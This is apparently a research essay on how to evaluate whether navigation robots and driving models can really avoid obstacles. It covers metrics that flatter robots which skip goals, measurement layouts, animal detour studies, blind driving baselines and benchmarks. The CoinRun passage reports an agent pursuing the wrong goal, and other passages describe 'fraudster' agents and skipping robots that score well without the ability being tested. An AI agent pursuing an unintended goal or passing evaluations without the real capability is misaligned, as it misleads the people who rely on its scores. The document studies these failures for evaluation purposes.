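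The enclosed goal lowers A's success rate to 0.90, although A made no mistake. Anderson and colleagues avoid this problem by checking that a route exists for every start and goal in their standard scenarios. Without the enclosed goal, A scores nine out of nine and B scores seven out of nine.

The evaluator has to use a map of the test site to decide which goals to exclude as unreachable, because the robot's own log is not reliable for this. B may record all three of its missed goals as unreachable. If the evaluator removed them on that basis, B would score seven out of seven and match A's perfect success rate.

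### Measures that flatter a robot that gives up

Several measures in recent papers cover only some of the trials. Yao and colleagues, for example, average navigation time over successful runs only. In one of their tests, the simulated pedestrians walked in tight groups, and an older rule-based method called social force reached the goal in only 32 of 1,250 runs (2.56%) and collided in the rest. But its average navigation time, 9.4 seconds, was the shortest in the comparison. The two versions of the paper's own method reached the goal in about 94% of runs and averaged 20 to 21 seconds. In social force's 32 successful runs, there were probably few people in the way.

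A smaller difference of the same kind appears in *GaussFly*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), which tests software for small drones. A learned method called NPE reached the goal in 60.5% of flights, and a planner called Hybrid-APF did so in 70%. Their SPL, which covers all flights, was 0.48 and 0.68. In successful flights, NPE took 329 steps on average and Hybrid-APF took 353, so a reader who saw only these times would choose the method that reaches the goal less often.

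The BARN finals also have such an average. Relative to a human driver's time on the same course, IN2BOT's average was 5.11, EW-Glab's 2.91 and Team Robo's 2.60. The teams with fewer successes had faster times. The organisers rank teams by successful trials and use time only to break ties, so a fast robot that often fails cannot beat a slower one that usually reaches the goal.

Averaging over every trial does not solve the problem if lower scores are better and a failure can lower the score. Yao and colleagues compute path length over all runs, and social force again had the shortest average in the test with groups, presumably because collisions ended most of its runs early. Wang and colleagues report average episode length, including failed runs, and treat shorter episodes as better. All three of their training methods had shorter episodes in an unfamiliar environment than in the training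 environment, but also lower success rates. With the standard method, the average length fell from 87 to 82 steps while the success rate fell from 93% to 74%. Early collisions may not fully explain the shorter episodes, because the environments also differ.

*CoFL* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests methods that draw a path on an overhead view of a room in response to an instruction. It reports how far the path ends from the intended end point and how often it hits an obstacle, but not how often a path arrives without a collision. Older methods drew paths that ended fairly near the target but collided in most cases, so the collision rate exposes the failure in this test. Neither measure would expose B's failure to reach a goal just behind a pallet, because B would end near the goal without a collision.

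The following table shows what a skipped goal does to these measures, assuming that the robot gives up without touching anything.

| Measure | Trials included | Effect of a skipped goal |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation time (Yao and colleagues) | Successful | None |
| Time to success (Zhang and colleagues) | Successful | None |
| Path length (Yao and colleagues) | All | Adds only the distance driven before giving up |
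| Average episode length (Wang and colleagues) | All | Adds only the steps taken before giving up |
| Final goal error (Liu and colleagues) | All | Adds the remaining distance, which may be small |
| SPL (Anderson and colleagues) | All | Adds zero, the lowest possible value |
| Navigation score (Wang and colleagues) | All | Adds −1, the lowest possible value |

The navigation score in the last row gives a successful run 1 − 2*T*ₛ/*T*ₘₐₓ, where *T*ₛ is the number of steps taken and *T*ₘₐₓ is the step limit, and gives every failure −1. B therefore gains nothing by giving up early. But a robot that stops at the pallet scores the same as one that crashes into it. Most owners would prefer the first, so evaluators should report the collision rate separately.

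### Whether skipping matters in use

When an evaluator finds that B reaches 70% of its goals, the owner may reply that this is good enough. Whether it is depends on the job. Xiao and colleagues note that delivery robots in restaurants and hotels and logistics robots in warehouses already rely on obstacle avoidance and goal-reaching. If a robot carrying one meal to one address skips that address, the mission has failed, and the other places it could have reached are no use to the customer.

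Missed goals matter less on a security patrol. Suppose a robot visits ten checkpoints, five times a night, and misses 30% of them at random on each round. The chance that it misses a particular checkpoint on all five rounds is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400, so by morning it has almost certainly visited every one. If its task is to look down a corridor, stopping half a metre short of the checkpoint will often do.

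As long as the pallet stays where it is, B misses the checkpoints behind it on every round, so a sixth round wouldn't help. Its success rate is 70%, the same as that of the robot that misses checkpoints at random, but by morning B has left three checkpoints unvisited, two of which it could have reached by another route. If the obstacles move from night to night, B misses different checkpoints each time and may visit all of them over a week.

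The robot's job also affects how soon anyone notices a skipped goal. A customer whose dinner hasn't arrived will complain the same evening. Each missed checkpoint on a patrol matters less, but no one is waiting there, so the robot could miss the same one for months unless someone reads the list of missed waypoints.

The missed places may also be the ones that matter most. Suppose a building manager sends B to check 100 fire exits, and boxes block five of them. B reaches the 95 clear exits and skips the rest. A report that covers only the exits B inspected will show no blocked exits. The list of missed waypoints would help if the manager treated a skipped exit as a possible problem with the building and sent someone to look, rather than dismissing it as a minor fault in the robot. Any robot that counts stock or takes measurements at its stops will have the same bias if it skips cluttered places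 and they differ from open ones.

A defender of outcome scores can answer by giving some goals more weight. If each detour goal in the ten-goal mission counts five times as much as an ordinary goal, the total weight is 18. A scores 17/18, or 0.94, and B scores 7/18, or 0.39. The weighted score is still an outcome score, and it doesn't require the evaluator to know how either robot works. Reporting results for each place over several rounds would also show that B always misses the same places.

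Skipping is therefore harmless in some jobs, such as a patrol with moving obstacles where no single visit matters much. It does matter for a delivery, or for a patrol that has to see the cluttered places, and a weighted score can reflect that if the test includes those places. The gap between A's and B's unweighted success rates equals the share of goals that need a detour. B will therefore score only two percentage points below A on a test site where 2% of goals need one, but 20 points below if the owner then sends it to a warehouse where 20% do.

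## The view that capability must be inferred from patterns across tests

An evaluator who knows that B reaches every clear goal and no detour goal can easily predict B's score from the mix of goals. People who think evaluators must infer capability want this kind of description because it still applies when the robot moves to a new building.

A single test result can't establish what a robot is capable of, because each result has several possible causes. If a robot doesn't reach the goal behind the pallet, its planner may be unable to find a detour, its scanner may have missed the open aisle, or it may have run out of time halfway around. If it does reach the goal, someone may have moved the pallet. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a paper on testing AI models, calls a single failed item "an observation rather than a diagnosis". It defines capability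 as a stable pattern of performance across groups of test items with similar conditions.

Further tests can rule causes out. If the robot always stops short of the pallet, its scanner evidently detects pallets. If it still fails with an hour to spare, the time limit isn't the problem. An evaluator can also help the robot with one part of the task and see whether it then succeeds. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) does this with AI models, comparing how they perform on a task alone with how they perform when given correct answers to the steps it depends on. For B, an evaluator could split the detour into three short legs, each ending at a clear goal. B would then get around the pallet, so its wheels, scanner and localization must be good enough, and it must lack a way of finding the route.

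### Measurement layouts

Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, turn this kind of reasoning into a statistical method. The evaluator describes each task by its features, such as the distance to the goal, and each agent by a profile with three parts:

- **Capabilities** are levels of skill, such as how far the agent can navigate.
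- **Biases** are preferences or limitations that help on some tasks and hurt on others, such as a tendency to turn right.
- **Noise** is variation that nothing else in the profile explains.

A measurement layout is a network of equations that takes the task's features and the agent's profile and gives the probability of success. Its basic equation compares a capability with what the task demands:

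*P* = σ(capability − demand + bias), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. With no bias, *P* is 0.5 when capability equals demand, 0.88 when capability is two units higher and 0.12 when it is two units lower. Capability is measured in the same unit as demand, so an agent with a navigation ability of 20 metres reaches goals 20 metres away about half the time.

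Most tasks need several skills. When one skill can't make up for another, the layout multiplies their probabilities. An agent with a 0.88 chance of navigating well enough and a 0.12 chance of seeing the goal therefore has about a 0.11 chance of success. Averaging the two would give 0.5, which is far too high for an agent that rarely sees the goal. The layout can add the probabilities instead when one skill can make up for another.

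For simple tasks in which an agent has to find a reward, Burden and colleagues use these equations:

navigation = σ(*N* − *d* × (1 + *r*/2) + *b* × *x*)

vision = σ(*V* − *s*)

success = (1 − *n*) × navigation × vision + *n* × ν

*N* is the agent's navigation ability, *d* is the distance to the reward, and *r* is 0 if the reward starts in front of the agent, 0.5 if it is to one side and 1 if it is behind. A reward behind the agent therefore counts as one and a half times as far away. The bias *b* is positive for an agent that favours the right, and *x* is −1, 0 or 1 for a reward on the left, in the centre or on the right. *V* is visual ability, and *s* is higher for smaller rewards. The noise level *n* mixes in a constant, ν, which is 1 minus the agent's average performance.

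The evaluator first runs the layout backwards, starting with no firm assumption about the agent's profile and computing which profiles would make the agent's successes and failures likely. The evaluator can then run it forwards to predict results on new tasks. The method needs results from only one agent, whereas many psychological tests compare a person with a population.

### How well the profiles predicted results

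Burden and colleagues first applied the method to the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which programs look for rewards in a simulated three-dimensional arena. They used the results of 68 entrants on 69 of the simpler tasks, without knowing anything about how the entrants worked.

Two entrants, AirbrainNM and daydayup, succeeded on 54% and 52% of the tasks, but their estimated abilities differed. On a scale up to 5.3, AirbrainNM had a navigation ability of 1.5 and daydayup about 3.5, while AirbrainNM had the higher visual ability. By these estimates, AirbrainNM struggled mainly with distant rewards and daydayup with small ones. The estimates are rough, since daydayup's navigation score has a standard deviation of about 1.3.

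To test the predictions, the researchers held back a fifth of the tasks, estimated the profiles from the rest, and repeated this 15 times. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Perfect predictions score 0, and predicting 50% every time scores 0.25. For entrants that succeeded on between 20% and 70% of tasks, the layout predicted results better than the entrant's overall success rate did. Entrants that nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed had little variation in their results to explain.

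Nobody knew the entrants' true abilities, so the researchers ran a second study with 30 synthetic agents. The tasks tested object permanence, the understanding that objects still exist when out of sight. They included controls with the reward in plain view, to show whether an agent failed only because it couldn't handle ramps or lava. Team A wrote a rule for each agent and used it to generate the agent's results. One agent, for example, succeeded 95% of the time without lava and 10% with it. Team B saw only the results and tried to work out what each agent was like.

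Team B described about three quarters of the agents correctly. For the agent that struggled with lava, predictions based on the layout had a Brier score of 0.067, against 0.250 for predictions based on the overall success rate. The layout-based predictions were better for 21 of the 30 agents, equally good for four and worse for five.

Two of those five agents, which Team A called "fraudsters", resemble robot B. They had no object permanence and went to where they had last seen the reward. This rule works on all the tasks except some in which the reward rolls behind a screen while the lights are out. Only 36 of the 2,188 tasks tested object permanence in this way. One fraudster succeeded on 99% of the tasks, and Team B concluded that both had object permanence. Burden and colleagues write that catching such agents would require giving the few decisive tasks more weight. Robot B benefits in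 the same way on a site where few goals need a detour.

### Detour tests in animals

Psychologists have long tested whether animals can make a detour. An animal sees food or another goal behind a barrier and has to move away from the goal to get around the barrier. Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2017), in *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, count at least 127 such studies on at least 96 species. In one of the earliest, dogs could see their owner through a window but had to go around by the door.

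The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler later put a wire fence between animals and food. Dogs and chimpanzees usually went around it, while chickens often tried to go straight through. But *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers* recounts that when the food lay directly behind the fence, a dog kept pushing against the wire. If a dog makes detours when the food is further away, its failure when the food is close doesn't show that it can't make them.

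Success can also mislead when an animal gets around a barrier only because it gave up. Kabadayi and colleagues describe how an animal might bump into the barrier several times, give up and walk away, then notice the food again at the end of the barrier and go to get it.

B could do the same on a patrol if the line to a goal is blocked from some starting points and clear from others. On one round, it skips the goal behind the pallet. On the next, it happens to start from the neighbouring aisle, where the line to that goal is clear, and drives straight there. A list of the places B visited that night would include that goal.

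Researchers have several ways to rule out simpler explanations. They compare opaque and transparent barriers. If an animal goes around the opaque one but bumps into the transparent one, it can find the route but can't resist heading for food it can see. *Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) demonstrate inhibitory control in a detour task* notes that many studies train animals on an opaque barrier first. Other studies offer several routes, only some of which lead to the goal, so an animal wandering at random will often fail. Some count only the first trial, before the animal can learn by trial and error.

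Researchers can also open a shortcut after the animal has learned the detour. Chickens that had made the same detour 75 to 80 times tended to ignore a shortcut, which suggests they were acting out of habit. Köhler also used the animal's path as evidence, taking one smooth movement around the barrier as a sign that the animal had solved the problem and zigzagging in front of it as a sign of chance.

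Even with these controls, a detour score can reflect something other than the ability to make detours. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, lists past experience, body condition, fear of new things and persistence as possible influences. Low persistence is the closest of these to goal skipping, because a bird that gives up early will score badly even if it could have found the way around.

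### Trying and succeeding

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a way to separate persistence from ability by adapting an old philosophical idea about human abilities to AI. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed whenever it "tried". The quotation marks are theirs, because they don't assume that models have intentions. In their sense, a model tries to do something when its output is best explained as directed at doing it.

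Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test of whether a model is trying to do a task. If a language model is trying to add 23 and 34, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, while rewording the question should not. The evaluator discards the results in which the model wasn't trying and checks how reliably it succeeded in the rest. If few results remain, they are weak evidence.

Their test is for language models, and they leave open what the best test would be for models trained by reinforcement learning. But the idea also applies to A and B if the evaluator makes the right change. Blocking the neighbouring aisle changes A's route but not where B stops, so only A's movement is directed at getting around the pallet. Moving the pallet a metre is not enough to tell them apart, because it changes both how A drives and where B stops.

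On this account, B never attempted a detour at the goals it skipped, so its lack of collisions there is no evidence that it can get around obstacles. An evaluator also should not discard the skipped goals and give B a perfect score for the other seven, since none of those needed a detour. The results therefore don't show whether B can make one.

Goal skipping can also hide an ability. If a time limit makes a robot drop a goal partway through a long detour and the evaluator counts this as a failed detour, the robot will appear unable to make long detours even if it can.

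Some definitions of capability don't mention trying. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a model has a capability if its average performance over a range of inputs stays significantly above a baseline. By that definition, A might lack the ability to make long detours when its time limit is short. But the paper also separates latent capabilities, which the right prompt or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. A's ability would be latent, since a longer time limit would bring it out, whereas no amount of extra time would help B.

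The conditional account has trouble with a model that won't try under any conditions. Harding and Sharadin consider a language model that training has permanently stopped from trying to produce hate speech. It might succeed if it tried, but it seems wrong to say that it can produce hate speech. One solution they mention is to ask whether the model could take some other action that would lead to success. A robot that drops every blocked goal on a list might still go around the pallet if someone sent it only that goal.

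They also distinguish a general ability from an ability in a particular deployment. A language model behind a perfect content filter could still produce harmful text, but its users would never see any. A robot's planner may be able to find detours, while the program that manages its goals deletes every blocked goal before the planner can look for one. An engineer who said the planner works would be right, and so would an owner who can't change the settings and said the robot doesn't go around pallets.

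### Adding a willingness to skip

A measurement layout could include skipping as a separate term. The following model is an illustration, not a published one. Let *b* be 1 for a detour goal and 0 for a clear goal. Let *w* be the probability that the robot drops a detour goal without trying to get around the obstacle, and let *c* be the probability that it gets around if it tries. Suppose nothing else goes wrong. Then

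*P*(arrival) = (1 − *wb*) × (1 − (1 − *c*)*b*).

Each bracket has the form Burden and colleagues use for ramps and lava, which affect the result only when present. The probability is 1 for a clear goal and (1 − *w*) × *c* for a detour goal.

Suppose a robot reaches 10% of its detour goals. It may try every time but succeed only one time in ten (*w* = 0, *c* = 0.1), or try one time in ten and always succeed (*w* = 0.9, *c* = 1). We can't distinguish these cases by counting arrivals, however many missions the robot runs, because the arrival rate, (1 − *w*) × *c*, is 0.1 in both.

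A record of attempts can distinguish the two robots. Over 100 detour goals, the first robot would attempt about 100 and succeed in 10, while the second would attempt about 10 and succeed in all of them. The evaluator would still know less about the second robot's ability, because 10 attempts provide less evidence than 100.

### Avoiding obstacles but missing the goal

B heads for the right place but can't get around what is in the way. The opposite happened in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random place the agent could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to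 the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its capabilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They recorded how each run ended, because counting coins alone would not have distinguished this from a failure of capability. They classed a run as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralization if it reached the end without the coin.

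The researchers also varied the game to find out what the agent was pursuing. When they let it pass through the wall at the end of the level, it kept moving right all 114 times it got there, so it was not simply heading for the wall. When they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier account of the experiment, notes that the agent sometimes ran into the coin by accident, so even collecting a coin is weak evidence that the agent was after it.

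The CoinRun agent doesn't strictly skip goals, because nothing suggests that it was ever pursuing the coin. But it shows that an agent can be able to avoid obstacles without pursuing the intended goal. The table below gives the four combinations of ability and goal pursuit, with results inferred from how each robot or agent works, assuming that robots that stop do so reliably.

| | Pursues the intended goal | Drops or ignores it |
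|---|---|---|
| **Can avoid obstacles** | Robot A with enough time: reaches detour goals, few contacts | A with a short time limit, or the CoinRun agent: often misses the goal, few contacts |
| **Cannot avoid obstacles** | A straight-line robot that keeps retrying: stays at the pallet, more chances of contact | Robot B: misses detour goals, few contacts |

The two cases on the right can produce the same arrivals and the same contacts. In the ten-goal mission, if A's time limit is too short for either detour, both A and B reach seven goals without a collision. With a longer limit, only A would also reach the two goals that require detours.

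### The choice of features

One objection to measurement layouts is that the profile depends on which features the evaluator includes. Burden and colleagues' own results support this. One synthetic agent could find hidden rewards only in tasks modelled on a three-cup game. Team B's layout had no term for the type of task, and the cup tasks happened to be the only object-permanence tasks without platforms. Team B therefore concluded that the agent had weak object permanence and trouble with platforms.

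The layout still predicted that agent's results almost perfectly, with a Brier score of 0.012, compared with 0.250 for predictions from the overall success rate. So accurate predictions don't show that a profile is correct. Suppose every detour goal in a building is in a dark corner, and the evaluator's layout includes lighting but not detours. The evaluator will wrongly conclude that B navigates badly in the dark, and will predict its results well until a pallet in a bright aisle forces B to take a detour.

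Burden and colleagues recommend revising a layout when its estimates stay uncertain, because this means there are too few tasks or a feature is missing. This check would have raised doubts about the cup agent, whose object-permanence estimate was 33 with a standard deviation of 11, on a scale that ends near 50. It would not have caught the fraudsters, whose estimates were near the top of the scale, with standard deviations of about 1.5.

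A single total score also depends on a choice of features, because it weights each kind of goal by how often it appears in the test, whether or not anyone chose those proportions deliberately. A layout at least makes the assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them. Its estimates are more accurate when it includes the right features. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in estimating object permanence was 0.28 across all 30 agents, but 0.13 for the 13 that Team A had built using only features in Team B's layout.

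The most important feature for a robot is easier to identify than the features behind object permanence, since an accurate map shows whether a goal is clear, requires a detour or is enclosed. The evaluator can put pallets in both bright and dark aisles to separate the effects of blockage and lighting. But the map doesn't show whether the robot tried to get around the pallet. If the layout has no term for skipping, A's short time limit will look like an inability to make detours, and running more missions with the same limit will make the evaluator more confident in this mistaken conclusion.

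## The view that the mechanism must be examined

A robot whose time limit is too short can seem unable to make detours, however many missions the evaluator runs. The limit is usually one number in the robot's settings, and people who think evaluators must examine the mechanism would rather read that number than infer it from results.

They mainly argue that any finite set of runs fits more than one mechanism. Suppose a robot gets around the pallet in all 50 runs. It may search a map for a route, or it may turn left whenever something blocks its path, which works because the open aisle happens to be on the left. Moving the pallet would rule out the second explanation, but an evaluator can only rule out mechanisms that someone has thought of. Burden and colleagues' Team B studied the two fraudsters' results and credited them with object permanence, but anyone who had read the fraudsters' rule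 would have known the fraudsters lacked it.

If a robot is built of separate programs, an evaluator can inspect the mechanism directly. On a Nav2 robot, the configuration file shows which planner the robot uses and the value of `stop_on_failure`. From those two settings, the evaluator can predict that B will plan a straight line to every goal and skip the ones it can't reach.

### Four checks on A and B

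A configuration file doesn't show how the programs will work together on the floor. To find out, an evaluator can read the log of abandoned goals and then change one part of the robot at a time. The table gives the expected results for the ten-goal mission. They are inferred from how A and B work, assuming that the robots reach the pallet before the enclosed goal and that the pallet isn't on a stored map. The sensor check has two versions.

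| Check | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Read the log of abandoned goals | Lists the enclosed goal | Lists the enclosed goal and both detour goals |
| Switch off the skip rule, so the robot keeps trying | Goes around the pallet, later gets stuck at the enclosed goal | Gets stuck at the pallet |
| Switch off the safety layer | Goes around the pallet | Hits the pallet, unless something else stops it |
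| Make the scanner report an empty floor | Hits the pallet | Hits the pallet |
| Make the scanner report a pallet that isn't there | Goes around it | Stops and skips the goal |

Reading the log is the easiest check because it requires no changes to the robot. The evaluator looks up each abandoned goal on a map of the site to see whether a route existed. On a Nav2 version of B, the error codes should also help. B's planner always returns a line, so all three failures would come from the controller, whereas A's single failure would come from a planner that found no route. The evaluator should also compare the log with the original list of goals, because the log may omit goals that software deleted before the robot set out.

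Switching off the skip rule lets an evaluator measure how well a robot completes detours separately from how often it attempts them. Without the rule, the share of detour goals that a robot reaches is its chance of getting around an obstacle when it tries. Of the two robots that each reached 10% of their detour goals, the one that always tried would stay at 10%, and the one that rarely tried would rise to 100%, or to less if it had been attempting only the easy detours. The evaluator also has to remove any time limit, since that makes a robot drop goals too. A learned agent may have no separate skip rule to switch off, but the evaluator can give it one goal at a time.

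A safety layer is software that overrides the robot's commands when a collision is close. Evaluators should switch it off only in simulation or with soft obstacles. B may have two such protections, a controller that predicts collisions and an independent monitor. If so, B would still stop at the pallet with only one disabled. If A starts to clip corners with both off, its planner steers too close to them and the protections had been preventing contact.

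In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested UniAD, a neural network that plans a car's path from camera images, with and without its final step, which shifts the path away from other road users. The step lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51%, but raised the rate at which paths crossed the edge of the road from 1.72% to 7.83%.

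The sensor check works better with false readings than with a covered scanner, because a robot may refuse to drive if it receives no data. When the scanner reports an empty floor, both robots hit the pallet, which shows that both rely on the scanner but not what they use it for. When the scanner reports a pallet that isn't there, A makes a detour and B stops. If neither false reading changes what a robot does, the robot must be getting around obstacles some other way, perhaps by following a memorised route.

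Li and colleagues found that VAD, another camera-based driving network, was planning mainly from the car's own motion. When they replaced every camera image with a blank one, VAD's score for detecting objects fell to zero. But the average distance between its planned paths and the human driver's rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres, and its collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%. Simulated snow, fog, glare and rain left the collision rate unchanged or slightly lower. When they instead halved the speed reading that VAD receives, the average distance rose to 3.19 metres and the collision rate to 1.71%.

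### Driving without a view of the road

A network that received no camera images had already done well on the same kind of test. The test uses nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes. It is an open-loop test, which means that a model plans the next three seconds from a recorded moment, but no car drives the plan. The evaluator measures the plan's distance from the human driver's path and checks whether a car following the plan would overlap another vehicle or a pedestrian.

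In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network, AD-MLP, that receives only 21 numbers, which describe the car's recent positions, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. AD-MLP's plans were on average 0.29 metres from the human's path, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, the best camera-based model in the comparison. Its collision rate was 0.19%, against 0.14% for VAD and 0.31% for UniAD. The difference in collision rate between AD-MLP and VAD is equivalent to two or three of the 4,819 test samples.

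Li and colleagues objected to AD-MLP's use of recent positions as an input. A human driver had produced those positions, which therefore gave the network information about good driving that it had not worked out itself. Li and colleagues removed the positions and called the resulting network Ego-MLP. They also scored a rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed, and added a measure of how often a path crosses the edge of the road. Their collision rates differ from Zhai and colleagues' partly because they used a finer grid to detect overlaps.

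| Model | Uses cameras | Distance from human's path | Collision rate | Crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, with the car's own motion as input | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, with the car's own motion as input | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Ego-MLP | No | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight ahead at current speed | No | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

On the first two measures, Ego-MLP matches models that perceive their surroundings. One reason is that 73.9% of the nuScenes data is straight driving, for which keeping the current speed and direction is usually enough. The human driver had also already dealt with the obstacles. If the driver was braking for a pedestrian, the deceleration is among the network's inputs, so the network can plan further braking without detecting the pedestrian. The turn command also contains information about the correct path, because researchers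 derive it from where the car went next. And because no car follows the plan, the next sample starts from the human driver's position, however bad the last plan was.

Robot B could pass a test like this even though it can't get around a pallet. Suppose A drives around the pallet. An evaluator then places B at successive points along A's route, facing the way A was facing, and has it plan the next half metre from each point. B plans a short straight line each time, which is nearly what A did and touches nothing, so the evaluator would record a low error and no collisions.

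The collision measure was also flawed, because with the usual grid of half-metre cells, about 2% of the human driver's paths overlapped an obstacle even though the car had hit nothing. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the test needs scenes that better distinguish between models, and they describe their network as a toy that couldn't drive in the real world.

### The tests that followed

*NAVSIM* (2024) keeps recorded driving but removes the easy scenes. Its developers dropped every scene in which a car that simply held its speed and direction would score above 0.8. The average score of such a car then fell from 79% to 22%, while the human driver's rose from 91% to 95%. The test simulates each planned path for four seconds and computes

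score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12.

NC measures whether the car avoids causing a collision, DAC whether it stays on the drivable surface, and TTC whether it keeps a safe time gap. C measures comfort and EP measures progress. Each lies between 0 and 1. Collisions while the car is stationary don't count against it, so a car that stops and stays put can score up to 7/12 (0.58) in a scene where it could have made progress.

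A network without cameras scored 65.6% on this test, while the models with sensors scored between 83.4% and 84.0%. Among the parts of the score that differ much, the gap is smallest for collisions, where the blind network got 93.0% and the others got 97.4% to 97.9%. For progress, the blind network got 62.8% and the others got about 79%.

According to *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey of driving models that use language, NAVSIM replaced nuScenes as the standard open-loop test from 2025, though more of the surveyed methods still report nuScenes results. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced a second version of NAVSIM because the first always starts from the human driver's position, so it misses errors that build up.

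Closed-loop tests catch such errors because the simulated car carries out its own plan and has to deal with the results. Bench2Drive has 220 routes, each with a situation such as a vehicle to overtake. *VECTOR-Drive* (2026) lists AD-MLP with a driving score of 18.05 out of 100, no completed routes, and 0% on both overtaking and braking. A leading model in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) scored 86.97 and succeeded on 71.97% of routes. The routes are only about 150 metres long, however, and the models had trained in the same simulated towns. A newer closed-loop test, WorldEngine, rebuilds 288 high-risk scenes from NAVSIM's recordings. In *ManeuverFlow* (2026), the car replans from new images as it moves through these scenes.

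Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared how eight methods rank on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The overall NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was 0.83 for the progress part alone and 0.45 for the collision part. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth in closed-loop driving, which the researchers attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. Eight methods is a small sample, and their collision scores varied little because all of them collided rarely.

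The blind networks partly support the mechanism view, because no one could tell from their nuScenes scores that they couldn't see. But AD-MLP's blindness showed up on Bench2Drive without anyone looking inside the network, and Ego-MLP's showed up, less clearly, in a count of how often it crossed the edge of the road. The baselines provide a way to check a test before relying on it. If a robot that certainly lacks an ability passes, the test doesn't measure that ability. An evaluator could run B through any proposed test of obstacle avoidance for the same reason.

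### Getting around walls without sight

Checking a robot's sensors can mislead an evaluator who assumes that a robot must see obstacles to get around them. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents that had no camera, scanner or touch sensor to reach a point in a house. Each agent received only the goal's coordinates and its own changes in position and heading. At each step it could move forward 25 centimetres, turn ten degrees or stop, and it had up to 2,000 steps.

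In houses new to it, the blind agent stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal in 95.1% of runs. A depth-camera agent from an earlier study did so in 94.0%. The blind agent took longer routes, with an SPL of 0.63 against 0.83.

The agent finds walls by bumping into them. When it tries to move forward and covers less ground than usual, it has probably hit something. A simple classifier using only the agent's memory could identify with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. The agent then follows the wall and spends most of a run near one. Without memory, agents almost never reached the goal, and the success rate kept rising until the memory covered about 1,000 steps.

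The blind agent makes detours, but it touches walls, so it doesn't avoid obstacles in the strict sense. When the researchers trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorised the shortest paths and did not learn to follow walls. Such an agent can presumably get around obstacles without seeing or touching them, as long as the furniture stays in place. It reached every goal in that house, which would have made it look like an excellent navigator if the researchers had not also tested it in new houses, where it reached none.

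Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from a blind agent's memory. Its drawings overlapped the true layout by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained agent. The researchers found no conclusive evidence of such a map in agents with depth cameras. An evaluator who required a readable map would therefore pass the blind agent, which bumps into walls, and might fail one with a depth camera even if it could find its way.

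### Information that doesn't reach the wheels

An evaluator may also find that a robot has the right information but doesn't act on it. OSMA-Bench, the October 2026 benchmark in *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, tests whether robots move more cautiously around obstacles that call for more caution. Its 625 simulated tasks combine five kitchen layouts, seven routes and 18 obstacles, except that the route ending at a person omits the human obstacle. The obstacles fall into three tiers: living, such as a baby or a dog; fragile, such as a vase; and robust, such as a cardboard box. For each layout and route, the obstacle changes but stays in the same position, so the route can't explain differences in how the robot moves.

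The benchmark's Semantic Sensitivity Index (SSI) measures whether the robot's caution follows the order of the tiers. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each run, record seven features of the motion. One is the robot's smallest distance from the obstacle. The others are the average and maximum of speed, acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), each divided by the distance to the obstacle, while the robot is within 1.25 metres of it.
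2. For each feature, layout and route, average the runs in each tier.
3. Compare the three pairs of tiers. If there are no ties, τ = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / 3.
4. Average τ over the layouts and routes, then over the seven features.

Suppose a robot stays 20 centimetres from robust objects, 50 from fragile ones and 40 from living ones. Two of the three pairs are in the expected order and one is reversed, so τ is 1/3 for that feature. An SSI of 1 means the order is always as expected, and −1 means it is always reversed. A robot that ignores the type of obstacle should score about 0.

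The researchers tested three types of policy. Vision-language-action models turn images and an instruction directly into motion commands. The other two types use a vision-language model, which takes images and text, either to pick waypoints marked on an image or to write a short program that sets the robot's distance and speed. The SSI covers only runs that every policy of the same type completed without a collision.

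| Policy type | Models tested | Successful runs that were collision-free | SSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs motion commands | 4 | 40.6% to 57.8% | −0.595 to −0.262 |
| Picks waypoints | 8 | 77.8% to 89.5% | −0.140 to 0.132 |
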